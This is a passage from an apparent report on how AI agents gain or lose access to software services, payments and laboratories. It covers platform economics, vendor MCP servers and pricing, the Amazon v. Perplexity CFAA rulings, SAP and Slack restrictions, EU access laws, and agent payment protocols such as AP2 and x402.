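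### Platforms with two groups of customers

Economists would recognise much of this as the pricing problem of a two-sided platform, a business that serves two groups, each of which benefits from the presence of the other. Shoppers want a payment card that many shops accept, and shops want to accept a card that many shoppers carry. *Delegation Rights* names work by Rochet and Tirole, Armstrong, and Parker and Van Alstyne as the standard framework. In simplified form, the most profitable price for one group is

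price = cost of serving the group − value it adds for the other group + markup

A platform can charge one group less because of the value that group brings to the other, but only if it can collect that value from the other group. The markup is also smaller when the group is quick to leave over price. The resulting price can be zero or negative, so some platforms give one group free access or pay it to join.

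A software vendor serves both the businesses that buy its software and the developers of outside apps and agents. For example, if one AI company's agents cost the vendor $2,000 a month to serve and make the software worth $30 a month more to each of 100 customers, they add $3,000 a month in value. The vendor can give those agents free access without losing money if it can collect at least $2,000 of that value through higher prices.

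The theory fits agents only partly. An outside app usually adds a function that the product lacked, but *Delegation Rights* argues that an agent working inside a customer's account isn't necessarily a separate participant. It may be the same customer working in a different way, in which case the second group has brought in nobody new. The vendor also becomes a supplier on someone else's platform, because the AI company decides which connectors its directory shows and in what order.

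### What happened to firms that opened their APIs

Companies faced a similar choice when deciding whether to let outside developers use their APIs. *How APIs Create Growth by Inverting the Firm* (Benzell, Hersh and Van Alstyne, 2023) studied 4,647 companies listed in the United States between 2007 and 2020, of which 177 had a public API in the ProgrammableWeb directory. It used a difference-in-difference method, comparing the change in adopters' market value after opening with the change in other companies' value over the same time. Adopters were worth an estimated 12.9% more than the comparison predicts two years after opening, and 38.7% more over the whole period.

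The gain depended on whether outsiders used the API. Companies whose APIs had no listed developers saw no significant increase. Neither did companies that used APIs only internally, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large benefit. The estimated effect was almost three times as large for APIs opened before 2012 as for later ones.

The APIs probably didn't cause all of this. About 95% of the estimated effect comes from differences between companies that opened an API and those that didn't, and little comes from when each API opened. If well-run technology companies tend to open APIs and also tend to grow, the estimate includes the effect of good management. There are also slight signs that adopters' value started to rise about six months before the recorded opening. Benzell and colleagues calculate that a $1 billion company would get back 516 times the $250,000 that a typical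 API project costs. If returns were that high, far more than 4% of companies should have opened one.

The study also used two other methods. The first compared adopters with an artificial company built from non-adopters whose value had previously followed the same path. This gave a larger effect, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 8% to a quadrupling of the company's value. The second method used shutdowns of popular APIs and removals of their functions. These events changed how central other companies' APIs were in the network of connected apps, through no choice of those companies. An increase of one standard deviation in a company's total centrality raised its market value by about 12.5%. This second result is the study's best evidence of cause and effect, but it covers only 66 companies and measures the value of being well connected rather than the value of opening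 an API.

Opening an API also carried a security risk. The odds of a data breach by a malicious insider were almost seven times as high in the two years after a company opened its API. This category includes outsiders using stolen credentials. The data contained only 44 such breaches, and the study found no significant increase in breaches overall. MuleSoft and Apigee, which both sell API software, paid for part of the research.

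The results may not carry over to agents. Amazon opened its product listings to other websites in 2002, and over 25,000 users joined in the first year. Those websites sent shoppers to Amazon, but an agent may keep the customer in its own chat window and use the vendor's product only to store records. Amazon also later used its partners' sales data to start selling 3% of their best-selling products itself, according to research cited by Benzell and colleagues. An AI company that can see which connectors people use most could likewise start competing with the vendors in its directory.

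### Blender, DaVinci Resolve and Cinema 4D

Three programs for 3D and video work gained official MCP servers in 2026, and their makers have quite different reasons to want one. Agents use all three on the customer's computer, so extra calls put almost no load on the makers' servers. An artist who uses an agent still needs the program, so the makers face little risk of losing seats.

Not every official server is a sales decision. Blender, a 3D program, is free, and its server comes from Blender Lab, whose projects rely on the Blender Development Fund and, Blender says, start outside the program's normal roadmap. Claude's directory has listed the server since April, according to Anthropic's *Blender* (2026), but users still have to install an add-on. Blender warns that the server runs AI-written code with nothing to stop it from deleting a user's data or sending it elsewhere, and recommends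 running it in a virtual machine. A business with paying customers might hesitate to release a tool with that warning.

Blackmagic Design gives away a basic edition of its video editor, DaVinci Resolve, and charges for the Studio edition. Version 21.1, released in September, works with Claude, Claude Code and ChatGPT Codex on jobs such as organising media and rendering in batches (FilmInk, 2026). Soria Parra and Delimarsky write that the built-in server is part of the Studio edition. In the same release, Blackmagic moved Python scripting to Studio because people had used it to unlock paid features in the free edition. Studio licences pay for the company's engineers, according to the release notes reproduced in No Film School's *DaVinci Resolve Gets AI Assistant Integration and Other New Features*.

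On the same day, Blackmagic opened one interface and limited another, Python scripting, to the paid Studio edition. Anyone whose agent controlled the free edition through Python scripts would now have to buy Studio or have the agent use the screen. A count of official servers would include the new interface but miss the new restriction.

Maxon added a server to its 3D program Cinema 4D in the same month. Soria Parra and Delimarsky mention setting up renders as one use. Blender was already in Claude's directory, so Maxon may have worried about losing artists who wanted to use an agent, but the timing alone isn't enough to show that.

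### Business software and the end of the simple seat

Companies that sell business software over the internet risk more by opening their services to agents, since they pay to serve every call and many of them charge per user. Several have opened their services anyway. Techzine (2026) reports that in April Salesforce announced more than 60 new MCP tools, usable from any compatible application, and that ServiceNow soon opened its workflows and approval chains to outside agents. Neither company requires customers to go through its own AI first.

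Some vendors now also supply skills that teach other companies' models to use their products. HubSpot and Atlassian, like Shopify, provide them through their MCP servers, and Anthropic says Carta will follow with one for drafting and issuing company shares. HubSpot's skill helps new customers get set up in Claude, which fits the motive of winning and keeping customers. Atlassian's skill helps Claude analyse a company's work using the records the company keeps in Atlassian's products. This makes those records more valuable, even if employees open Atlassian's pages less often.

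HubSpot's position shows how strong the pressure to open services to agents can be. *Co-founder Brian Halligan returns as HubSpot CEO, replacing Rangan* (Dina, 2026) reports that Halligan returned as chief executive in November 2026 and told Bloomberg he didn't want the company to shrink or be bought by a private equity firm. A week later, *HubSpot Headless Pricing* (Touil, 2026) reported that HubSpot would charge nothing extra per seat when Claude or ChatGPT works in its database. Customers pay with credits, or units of usage, when agents contact people or fill in missing customer details on a large scale. This pricing makes sense if HubSpot expects to lose few seats by allowing agents in, or many customers by keeping them out.

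Other companies are also charging for work as well as for people:

- HubSpot has introduced seats and credits for new customers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to Martech Notes' *HubSpot Launches Seats-and-Credits Pricing for New EMEA Customers* (2026).
- Salesforce sells Agentforce by credits, conversations, users and resolved cases, while monday.com sells seats plus AI credits, according to Frontier's *Salesforce and monday.com Shift AI Agent Pricing Beyond Seats* (2026).
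- Atlassian measures its customers' use of Rovo, the steps in their automated workflows and some of the requests that an AI agent resolves alone. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agents are changing how businesses pay for software*, gives 3 December 2026 as the start of most limits and billing.

These prices mostly cover the vendors' own AI. They protect a vendor's income when customers need fewer seats, but they don't show what the vendor would charge an outside agent. Techzine reports that SAP charges for each call through its new MCP gateway, which is a clearer example of pricing for outside agents.

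Vendors whose revenue never depended on seats have less to lose from agents. Klaviyo, a marketing software company, says in its *Annual Report* (2026) that it sells "based on engaged consumer relationships and outcomes, not on seats". If an agent runs more campaigns and reaches more consumers, Klaviyo should earn more, even if few people sign in.

Customers may not like the new prices. *What HubSpot's Customer Harness refounding means for you* (Owen, 2026) describes SaaStr, a business run by three people and more than 20 agents. Its bill from one vendor rose 40% in a year, almost entirely because of AI use. This is an extreme case, since few businesses have seven agents per employee. But if bills like that became common, customers would have a reason to limit their agents' calls even where access is technically open.

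### Private terms and unused servers

The more a company gives up to open its services to agents, the stronger the evidence that it wants agents to use them. Blackmagic spent engineering time on a server inside its main product, and HubSpot gave up the chance to charge for ordinary calls. Both probably expect agents to matter to their customers. A company that wraps an existing API in a small server and submits it to a directory risks very little, so its listing is weak evidence that it wants agents to do much.

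A vendor that opens its service to agents also chooses which functions to include, usually a small part of its API. It can therefore announce that it is open to agents while leaving out the functions that would let customers cancel seats or export all their records to a competitor.

Contracts between vendors and AI companies are mostly private. An AI company might promise a vendor a prominent place in its directory, or a large customer might negotiate higher call limits than the public ones. Two customers with the same model and connector could therefore have very different access, with no public record of the reason.

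Announcements are also weak evidence of use. When Anthropic announced the new skills in November, customers on its Enterprise plan couldn't use them yet, and those on its Team plan needed an administrator to turn them on. Vendors know how many calls outside agents make, how many of those calls fail and how many of the customers using those agents cancel seats. If a few large vendors published those three numbers, researchers could replace the invented figures in the break-even example with real ones.

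## Court rulings and contract terms that restrict agents

A company that doesn't want outside agents in its service can block them, forbid them in its terms or take their developer to court. Any of these can leave an agent able to do less, even if its model improves. The best-documented dispute is between Amazon and Perplexity, the search company that makes the Comet browser.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

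Comet runs on the user's own computer, like Chrome, and has an optional AI assistant that can shop. When a user asks it to find a kettle on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, which the browser follows from the user's computer. Perplexity's servers receive images of Amazon's pages but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The appeals court later based its decision on this fact.

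According to the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products weren't allowed to use Amazon's store. Programs that visit a website usually identify themselves with a short line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to send a string that would have shown the assistant was active and let Amazon block it.

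Amazon blocked Comet from customers' accounts on 19 August 2025. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded the block. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the user-agent string after the block. On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer told Perplexity to stop using Comet's agents in the store (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*).

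Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Judge Maxine Chesney first indicated that the decision was close, then granted the order on 9 March 2026, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* (2026). In her view, Amazon had strong evidence that Perplexity was entering password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's.

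Chesney delayed the injunction for a week so that Perplexity could ask the appeals court to suspend it. The appeals court suspended it, and Ballard Spahr (2026), a law firm, confirms that the injunction never took effect. Comet therefore didn't lose access to Amazon through this injunction, although a forecaster reading the March headlines could easily have thought it did.

### Who "accessed" Amazon's computers

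On 4 August 2026, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the injunction. Another law firm's analysis, Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), describes the issue as one that no earlier decision had settled.

To win under the CFAA, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization and obtained information by doing so. It must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The panel ruled only on whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers, and it interpreted "accessed" to mean "entered".

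Amazon argued that Perplexity is responsible for what the assistant does because Perplexity's servers direct it. Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser. Safari can fill in a shopper's address and payment details at checkout, but the shopper is still the one using Amazon.

The two main precedents didn't settle the matter. The Ninth Circuit had held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to go out on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, but the court assumed, without discussing it, that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's computers. A lower court had declined to hold BrandTotal liable for a browser extension that copied data Facebook had already sent to users. That extension only collected data passively, while Comet's assistant actively navigates the site.

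Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion, noted that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or an organisation. The assistant is a tool, so either the user or Perplexity must be gaining access. The panel decided that it was the user, and that Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and Amazon's interpretation could have exposed Comet's users to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access.

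Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the judges either. Amazon said the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the judges considered a worse shopping experience a more abstract harm than those in earlier cases. They were also unsure how far users would hold the assistant responsible, since the users had chosen to use it. They found the evidence of security risks limited too.

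### Limits of the ruling

The panel decided that Amazon was unlikely to win under these two laws, which is not a final judgment. Smith limited the decision to the facts presented and left open whether Perplexity could control the assistant in a way that counts as access. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that website owners may still have other claims, including breach of their terms of service. According to a footnote in the opinion, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms for users.

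Under this reasoning, an agent's legal protection may also depend on where it runs. Meta's shopping agent, Muse, runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). If that machine connects to Amazon directly, a court could, without contradicting the Comet decision, find that Meta accessed Amazon's computers. The same model could then carry less legal risk in a browser on the user's computer than in a cloud service.

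### Blocking and contract claims since August

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set terms for agents that enter their systems, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September.

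Ten days later Amazon began blocking Muse. People who sent it to shop saw a pop-up notice that an unauthorized AI agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon had asked Meta to leave its store out of Muse, but Meta had declined. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says the credentials go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. TechSpot reports that Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

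On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, accusing it of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that did not match what Perplexity's own servers did. Constantin describes the new complaint as relying on contract law rather than hacking law. However, if Amazon proves that the servers did more than the panel believed, it might also reopen the question of access, because the panel limited its ruling to the record it had.

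Contract claims also have difficulties. The pop-up cites conditions that Amazon's customers accepted, but Amazon is unlikely to want to sue its customers. To win against an agent's developer, Amazon would probably have to show that the developer also accepted the conditions or wrongly caused customers to break them.

Blocking an agent is faster than going to court, but it only works while Amazon can recognise the agent. A weaker method is to list unwanted bots in `robots.txt`, a file that tells automated programs which parts of a site to avoid. By November 2025 Amazon had added ChatGPT-User, which fetches live information for ChatGPT's users, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). The listing isn't legally binding and a bot can ignore it, as EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out.

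### SAP's endorsed routes for agents

Unlike Amazon, which runs a public store, SAP sells software that companies use to manage their own purchasing, accounting and inventory. The customer owns the data and usually wants the agent to work with it, but SAP can still restrict how the agent accesses that data.

SAP published its API policy on 27 April 2026. The policy bans API use by AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls", except through routes that SAP endorses, as quoted in CustomerThink's *SAP Draws a Perimeter around Agentic AI*. The same paragraph of the policy bans scraping and large-scale data extraction outside those routes.

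Suppose the factory that bought the valves keeps its orders, deliveries and invoices in SAP. Every night, a script fetches all three records in a fixed order. SAP doesn't expect the policy to affect integrations like this if they use published APIs for their documented purpose. But if an agent looks at an invoice, decides it needs the order and then requests the delivery record, it would need an endorsed route because it is choosing the sequence of API calls, even though it makes the same three requests as the script.

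ASUG, an SAP user group, lists three routes that SAP recommends:

- **Joule agents:** An outside agent passes a job to one of SAP's own agents through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for communication between agents.
- **The MCP Gateway:** The customer turns selected APIs into MCP tools. The gateway gives each registered agent a limited credential, controls its traffic and logs its calls.
- **Business Data Cloud:** The customer uses this service to extract data.

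Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) notes that the policy also restricts workarounds through proxies, custom code or impersonation. Customers can still write their own interfaces but can't use them to get an agent around the rules. An agent that writes and runs code for SAP's API might therefore break the customer's contract even if the code works correctly.

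SAP's main argument, made in slides explaining the policy, is that automated AI traffic is growing several times faster than human activity and causes unpredictable spikes that its older APIs weren't built to handle. Its chief executive, Christian Klein, has said that SAP must slow down an API when it receives millions of calls, according to ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access*. SAP also warns of "shadow agents" that get past a company's normal security.

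These are good reasons to limit call volume and to require agents to identify themselves, but weaker reasons to treat an agent differently from a script that makes the same number of calls. Still, an agent's traffic is harder to predict than a script's, and a record of which agent made which call would help a customer investigate a wrong payment. SAP's gateway provides such a record, but another company's gateway could too.

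Customers mainly object that SAP is gaining control over access to their data. Forrester advises chief information officers to push back. DSAG, another SAP user group, wants SAP to clarify how the policy fits into existing contracts, and E3 Magazine quotes a DSAG board member calling the situation unacceptable. SAP replies that customers don't have to use Joule and can use any outside AI platform that connects through an endorsed route. This locks customers in less than requiring them to buy SAP's own AI would, but they still depend on SAP for the route and its price. SAP already charges for calls through its gateway, and Forrester warns of a sharp price change in 2027.

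On 9 June 2026, SAP released a security patch for ODP-RFC, an interface that some customers had used to copy data into other companies' systems. Reports that enforcement began that day can wrongly suggest that SAP started enforcing restrictions on agents. According to SAP's slides, ODP-RFC is the only interface it has prohibited so far. Customers can postpone the patch until 31 December 2026, and ASUG says SAP has no current plans to restrict an alternative, ODP over OData.

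According to the slides, SAP will not block agents automatically and will talk with the customer before restricting anything. *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule* (Tredger, 2026) reports that in October SAP's chief technology officer, Philipp Herzig, described the company's approach to outside agents as open, with "full interoperability" through its agent gateway. Going into December, SAP's contracts therefore ban agents that don't use its endorsed routes, but there is little sign that SAP is technically blocking them. A company that follows its contract would still lose access for those agents, while one that ignores the policy might notice no change.

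### Salesforce's apps and Slack's messages

Salesforce is more open with its main product, whose MCP tools work with any compatible application, but the customer's administrator still has some control over which applications connect. In September 2025, after attackers had tricked employees at several companies into approving a malicious app, Salesforce began blocking most users from connecting outside apps that an administrator hadn't installed. After that, an agent that an employee had set up alone could need the administrator's approval.

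Slack, which Salesforce owns, restricts how much data outside apps can take. In May 2025 it changed its API terms to forbid bulk export of messages and the use of API data to train language models. It also limited new commercial apps from outside its marketplace to one request a minute for a channel's history, with at most 15 messages per request. Apps that a company built for its own use could make about 50 requests a minute, with up to 1,000 messages each.

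An app would need 46 days to read a million messages under the lower limit but only 20 minutes under the higher one, whichever model it used. The AI search company Glean, which had kept its own searchable copy of customers' Slack messages, told those customers that the new terms would limit how they could use their data with Glean.

Slack has since offered a search interface and an MCP server, so an agent can look up messages when it needs them. An agent may therefore find what a colleague said about Thursday's meeting as well as before, but it would have a much harder time finding every broken promise to a customer in five years of messages, because those messages share no phrase it could search for.

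SAP's rule depends on whether the caller is an agent, while Slack's depends on who distributes the app and how much data it retrieves. Both companies allow agents through some routes and restrict others, so a forecaster who recorded each simply as "open" or "closed" would probably get both wrong and would miss the difference between their rules.

### Websites that block or charge automated visitors

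Most websites can't negotiate with every AI company, so many leave that to a company that already handles their traffic. The largest of these is Cloudflare, which serves about a fifth of all websites. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers on new customers' sites unless the owner chose to allow them. A crawler is a program that collects pages in bulk, for example to train a model.

At the same time, Cloudflare opened a private trial of a system called pay per crawl. When a crawler requests a page, the server replies with the code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. If the crawler's operator is willing to pay, the crawler repeats the request with a line accepting the price. Cloudflare then delivers the page, collects the money and passes it to the site's owner.

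The system suits crawlers better than shopping agents. If each page costs a cent, an agent that compares 50 products spends 50 cents before it buys anything. This might be fine when buying a refrigerator but not a pair of socks. The developer, the user or the shop would have to pay, and a shop usually wants people to see its products for free.

Cloudflare also supports a way for agents to identify themselves. The agent's operator signs each request with a secret cryptographic key, and the website checks the signature with the matching public key. Another program can copy an agent's user-agent string, but it can't produce the signature without the secret key. Signing requests would address part of Amazon's complaint about Comet and Muse. It would also make both agents easy to block, so developers have little reason to adopt it unless websites give identified agents better access than anonymous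 ones.

### Laws that require access

Governments can also take the decision away from a service's owner. Several laws already do this, mostly without mentioning AI agents:

| Law | Status | What it can open to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Markets Act | Has bound the first "gatekeeper" platforms since March 2024 | The user's own data on the platform, and some features of phones' operating systems |
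| EU Data Act | Has applied since 12 September 2025 | Data from connected products, such as cars and factory machines |
| EU payment services rules (PSD2) | Have applied since January 2018 | Bank account data and payments, through a licensed company |
| US bank-data rule (Section 1033) | Final in October 2024, but a court barred enforcement in October 2025 | Bank account data |

The Digital Markets Act applies to very large platforms that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers, including Amazon's marketplace. European customers can authorise another company to receive their data from a gatekeeper continuously and in real time. An agent might therefore be able to see someone's past Amazon orders. But the right to receive data doesn't clearly include a right to place new orders, which Amazon is trying to stop agents from doing.

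The EU's Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to give competitors free access to the operating system features that their own services use. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must do this for AI features on Android. If an outside assistant gained the same control over a phone's apps as Google's Gemini, it could do more for its users without any change to its model.

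Under the Data Act, the user of a connected product can have its data sent to another company, unless that company is a gatekeeper such as Google. A farmer could give an agent the data from a tractor, for example, even if the manufacturer would rather keep it. The law also requires cloud services to help customers switch to a competitor, and from 12 January 2027 it bans charges for switching. This could help a company move its records out of a service that restricts agents, but it wouldn't let an agent work inside that service.

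Bank rules are broadest in Europe, where they cover actions as well as data. With the customer's consent, a licensed company can read an account and start a payment from it, and the bank can't refuse just to keep the business. An agent's developer needs a licence or a licensed partner. The customer must also confirm most payments, for example with a code or a fingerprint, so an agent usually can't pay on its own.

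In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a similar rule on account data in October 2024, then decided to reconsider it. A federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule while it did so. By then, JPMorgan Chase had begun negotiating fees with the companies that pass bank data to other apps. During this period, a budgeting agent in Paris had a legal right to its user's bank data through a licensed company, while one in New York depended largely on private agreements.

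### Losing access without a change of model

Muse is the clearest case of an agent losing an ability. It could shop on Amazon one day and was blocked by a pop-up the next. Perplexity's Comet lost access to customers' Amazon accounts in August 2025 but, according to Amazon, regained it within a day. The immediate cause in both cases was a technical block. The courts had to decide whether Perplexity must stop accessing the accounts permanently, and the injunction that would have forced it to stop never took effect.

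A better model can't always make up for lost access. Suppose a user gives an agent 100 shopping errands, 40 of them on Amazon, and it completes 80% of those it can attempt. If Amazon blocks the agent and no other shop sells those 40 items, it completes 48 errands instead of 80, and even a perfect model would complete only 60. But many products are available from other shops. If the agent can buy 30 of the 40 items elsewhere, it completes 72 errands, although its user may pay more or wait longer.

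A company can't easily replace its own records in this way. If its purchase orders are in SAP, no other service has them. Restrictions on agents' use of business software could therefore matter more than the Amazon dispute, even though they have led to much less litigation. No public figures show how many tasks agents stopped doing because of SAP's policy or Slack's terms.

The legal record is also a poor guide to whether agents' access is shrinking overall. Disputes produce letters, complaints and rulings, while an agreement between two companies may produce only a private contract and a new directory entry. Salesforce announced more than 60 new tools for agents in the same month that SAP published its policy. Some losses also go unrecorded, such as when a small developer quietly drops a feature after receiving a warning letter.

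A regular test would measure restrictions on agents better than counting lawsuits. Researchers could run one unchanged agent on the same few hundred services every month, with valid accounts, and record whether it got in. For each refusal, they would note whether the cause was a technical block, a contract term, a price or the lack of an administrator's approval. They would also have to check each service's terms separately, because an agent can often get into a service whose terms forbid it.

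## Records of agents acting on money, laboratories and machines

Most agent actions today change documents, code and database records, which people can usually restore. Some agents can also spend money, run laboratory equipment, move robots and place phone calls. Developers have published many tools for these actions, especially payments, but there are few records of agents using them, and most of the recorded payments are tiny.

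### Servers that can make payments

Stein counted 47 public MCP servers able to execute payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. This 34-fold increase is close to the 36-fold increase in public tools of all kinds, so payment servers grew about as fast as the overall supply. By February 2026 they made up about 8% of the servers in the study. The AI model's labels for this group are only moderately reliable, since six human reviewers agreed with 83% of them (kappa = 0.42).

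Many of these servers move cryptocurrency. The sender usually can't recover a transfer unless the recipient sends it back, whereas a bank can often reverse a card payment.

Stein found relatively few action tools for most occupations where decisions have serious consequences, but more than expected for accountants and financial managers. Medical tools could process images but not authorise a prescription. Private servers at banks and hospitals may do more.

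### How an agent gets permission to pay

Card payments normally rely on a person clicking "buy". The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is one attempt to replace that click with something a bank can check. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced the protocol's transfer to the alliance, an industry association that develops open standards.

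Suppose a concert ticket goes on sale within the hour. The user will pay up to $200 for it but will be in a meeting when sales open. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* and the longer *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describe how the purchase would work:

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the user wants. The user approves this, for example with a fingerprint, on a screen run by ordinary code with no language model involved.
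2. The approval produces two signed mandates. One sets out what the agent may buy and the other limits how it may pay. Both contain the agent's public key, so another program can't use them.
3. The agent picks a ticket, and the seller returns a signed checkout with the final price, $199.
4. The agent signs two further mandates for this exact purchase. Each contains a hash of the checkout, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered it.
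5. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, compares the payment with the user's limits. If it passes, the provider releases a payment token restricted to this purchase.
6. The seller checks its own mandate and passes the token to its payment processor. The card issuer then approves or refuses the payment, and it can ask the user to confirm in a banking app.
7. The seller and the processor return signed receipts, and the money moves through the card network as usual.

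These are the limits in the user's payment mandate, shortened from the example in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, with amounts in cents:

```json
{
  "constraints": [
    {"type": "payment.amount_range",
     "currency": "USD", "min": 0, "max": 20000},
    {"type": "payment.allowed_payees",
     "allowed": [{"name": "Demo Merchant"}]}
  ],
  "iat": 1777342357,
  "exp": 1777345957
}
```

The last two lines give the mandate's creation and expiry times in seconds. These are 3,600 apart, so the mandate lasts an hour. Other mandates can allow repeated payments, such as one a month for a year within a total budget.

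Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) reports that lawyers and payment specialists at a June 2026 meeting worried about an agent that has a £200 limit and finds the product for £202. Under AP2, the payment would fail at step 5, because ordinary code compares the price with the limit and the agent can't change the result. But a mandate doesn't ensure that a purchase is sensible. An agent that bought a $199 seat behind a pillar would pass every check unless the user had excluded such seats.

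If the buyer disputes the charge, the mandates and receipts show what the user allowed and what the seller offered. AP2 leaves the rules for deciding the dispute to others, and they remain unsettled. Participants at the June meeting pointed out that the law has no recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent, though they considered liability relatively clear for retail purchases with limits set in advance. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, has released a draft framework for agent payments for comment.

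AP2's designers acknowledge that an ordinary online checkout is often enough when the user is present. The protocol is therefore most useful for purchases that nobody is watching, where mistakes are also likely to go unnoticed the longest.

### Very small payments between programs

An agent may also need to pay a fraction of a dollar for one database lookup. A card's fixed fee would be more than the price of the lookup, and the user's time spent approving the payment might be worth more too. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* estimates that each manual confirmation costs 3 to 10 cents of the user's time. At that rate, separately approving 1,000 one-cent lookups, which total $10, would take $30 to $100 worth of the user's time.

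The x402 protocol avoids both costs. It works much like Cloudflare's pay per crawl, except that the buyer's program signs an authorization for each payment. An intermediary then checks the authorization and records the payment on a blockchain. Nearly all the money is in USDC, a cryptocurrency designed to be worth one dollar.

Because the blockchain is public, anyone can add up these payments. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain intelligence company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) counted 198.9 million payments since May 2025, totaling $52.7 million, or about 26 cents each on average. Much of this wasn't ordinary trade, and $25.6 million remained after Hodge removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers.

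A scheduled script leaves the same record as an agent, so Hodge used two tests to estimate the agents' share. The looser one counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter one also required the pattern to last for months and the payer either to appear in a public registry of agents or to pay more than one seller. Agents' share of the $25.6 million came to 7.5% (about $1.9 million) under the looser test and 0.6% (about $150,000) under the stricter one.

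Even the higher figure could be too low, because both tests count an agent that keeps buying one service at one price as a script. The looser test could also count a script that pays varying prices as an agent. The range still suggests that the full $52.7 million is at least several times what agents spent, unless single-purpose agents are very common.

There is little sign of steady growth in x402 payments either. CryptoSlate reports that their value, adjusted to remove suspect activity, fell 77% from a peak of $5.15 million in November 2025, although the number of payments later recovered. The opening presentation at the June meeting raised the possibility that incentives had inflated early demand.

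Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, based on research that Visa funded, gives a lower total of $15.0 million in 109.6 million payments up to 21 April 2026, after excluding test payments and fake trading. The average payment is therefore about 14 cents, although Visa describes it as a fraction of a cent. The same research found only about $25,000 in payments in the first few weeks of MPP, a newer protocol from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo.

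### Agents' share of all payments

Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but didn't disclose how many came from agents (Hobart-Williams, 2026, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*). Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, expects its agent business to remain "very small" next to the rest of the company through 2027. All the x402 payments that Hodge counted over about 16 months, whether or not agents made them, equal 0.07% of the number of transactions Visa handles in one year.

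The best available estimate, from research that Mastercard cited in July 2026, is that agents mediated 0.4% of online purchases worldwide and 0.2% of their value. "Mediated" could include purchases where the agent found the product and a person paid, so the share where the agent made the payment may be lower. In September, Visa CEO McInerney said that people were using AI to shop but weren't yet letting agents control the payment (PYMNTS, *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t*, 2026).

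OpenAI tried to combine the two with Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT. Use among American consumers stayed low from launch until OpenAI discontinued it, according to Forrester's *Agentic payments in B2C commerce*. In China, Alipay supports purchases through Alibaba's Qwen app. The Visa and x402 figures largely leave out China, so they are a poor guide to use there.

Card companies tend to publicise firsts. Mastercard announced New Zealand's first authenticated agent transactions, made with the bank Westpac, and mentioned pilots in Australia, the United Arab Emirates and Latin America. Such announcements show only that the connection works. Visa has almost 50 live AI partners and expects to double that number within months, but the number of connected partners also doesn't show how many purchases agents make.

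The number of payment servers is therefore a poor measure of how much agents spend. For many online purchases, a missing interface no longer seems to be the main obstacle. People may not want agents to make the decision, and some sellers, including Amazon, don't want outside agents in their shops. Visa expects businesses to adopt agent payments before consumers do, starting with automatic invoice payments. An agent at the valve factory could then pay for the 95 boxes that arrived, if it could read the delivery record.

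### Laboratories that take instructions through an API

A remote laboratory, often called a cloud laboratory, runs experiments for customers who never visit. The customer's software sends a protocol, a list of steps such as moving a measured amount of liquid into a numbered well on a plate, keeping the plate warm and measuring how brightly each well glows. The laboratory's software checks that the ingredients are in stock and that its machines can handle the volumes. It then schedules the steps and returns the measurements as a data file when the machines finish.

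To an agent, this looks much like any other slow API call. The main differences are that the reply may take a day and staff still have to refill the machines.

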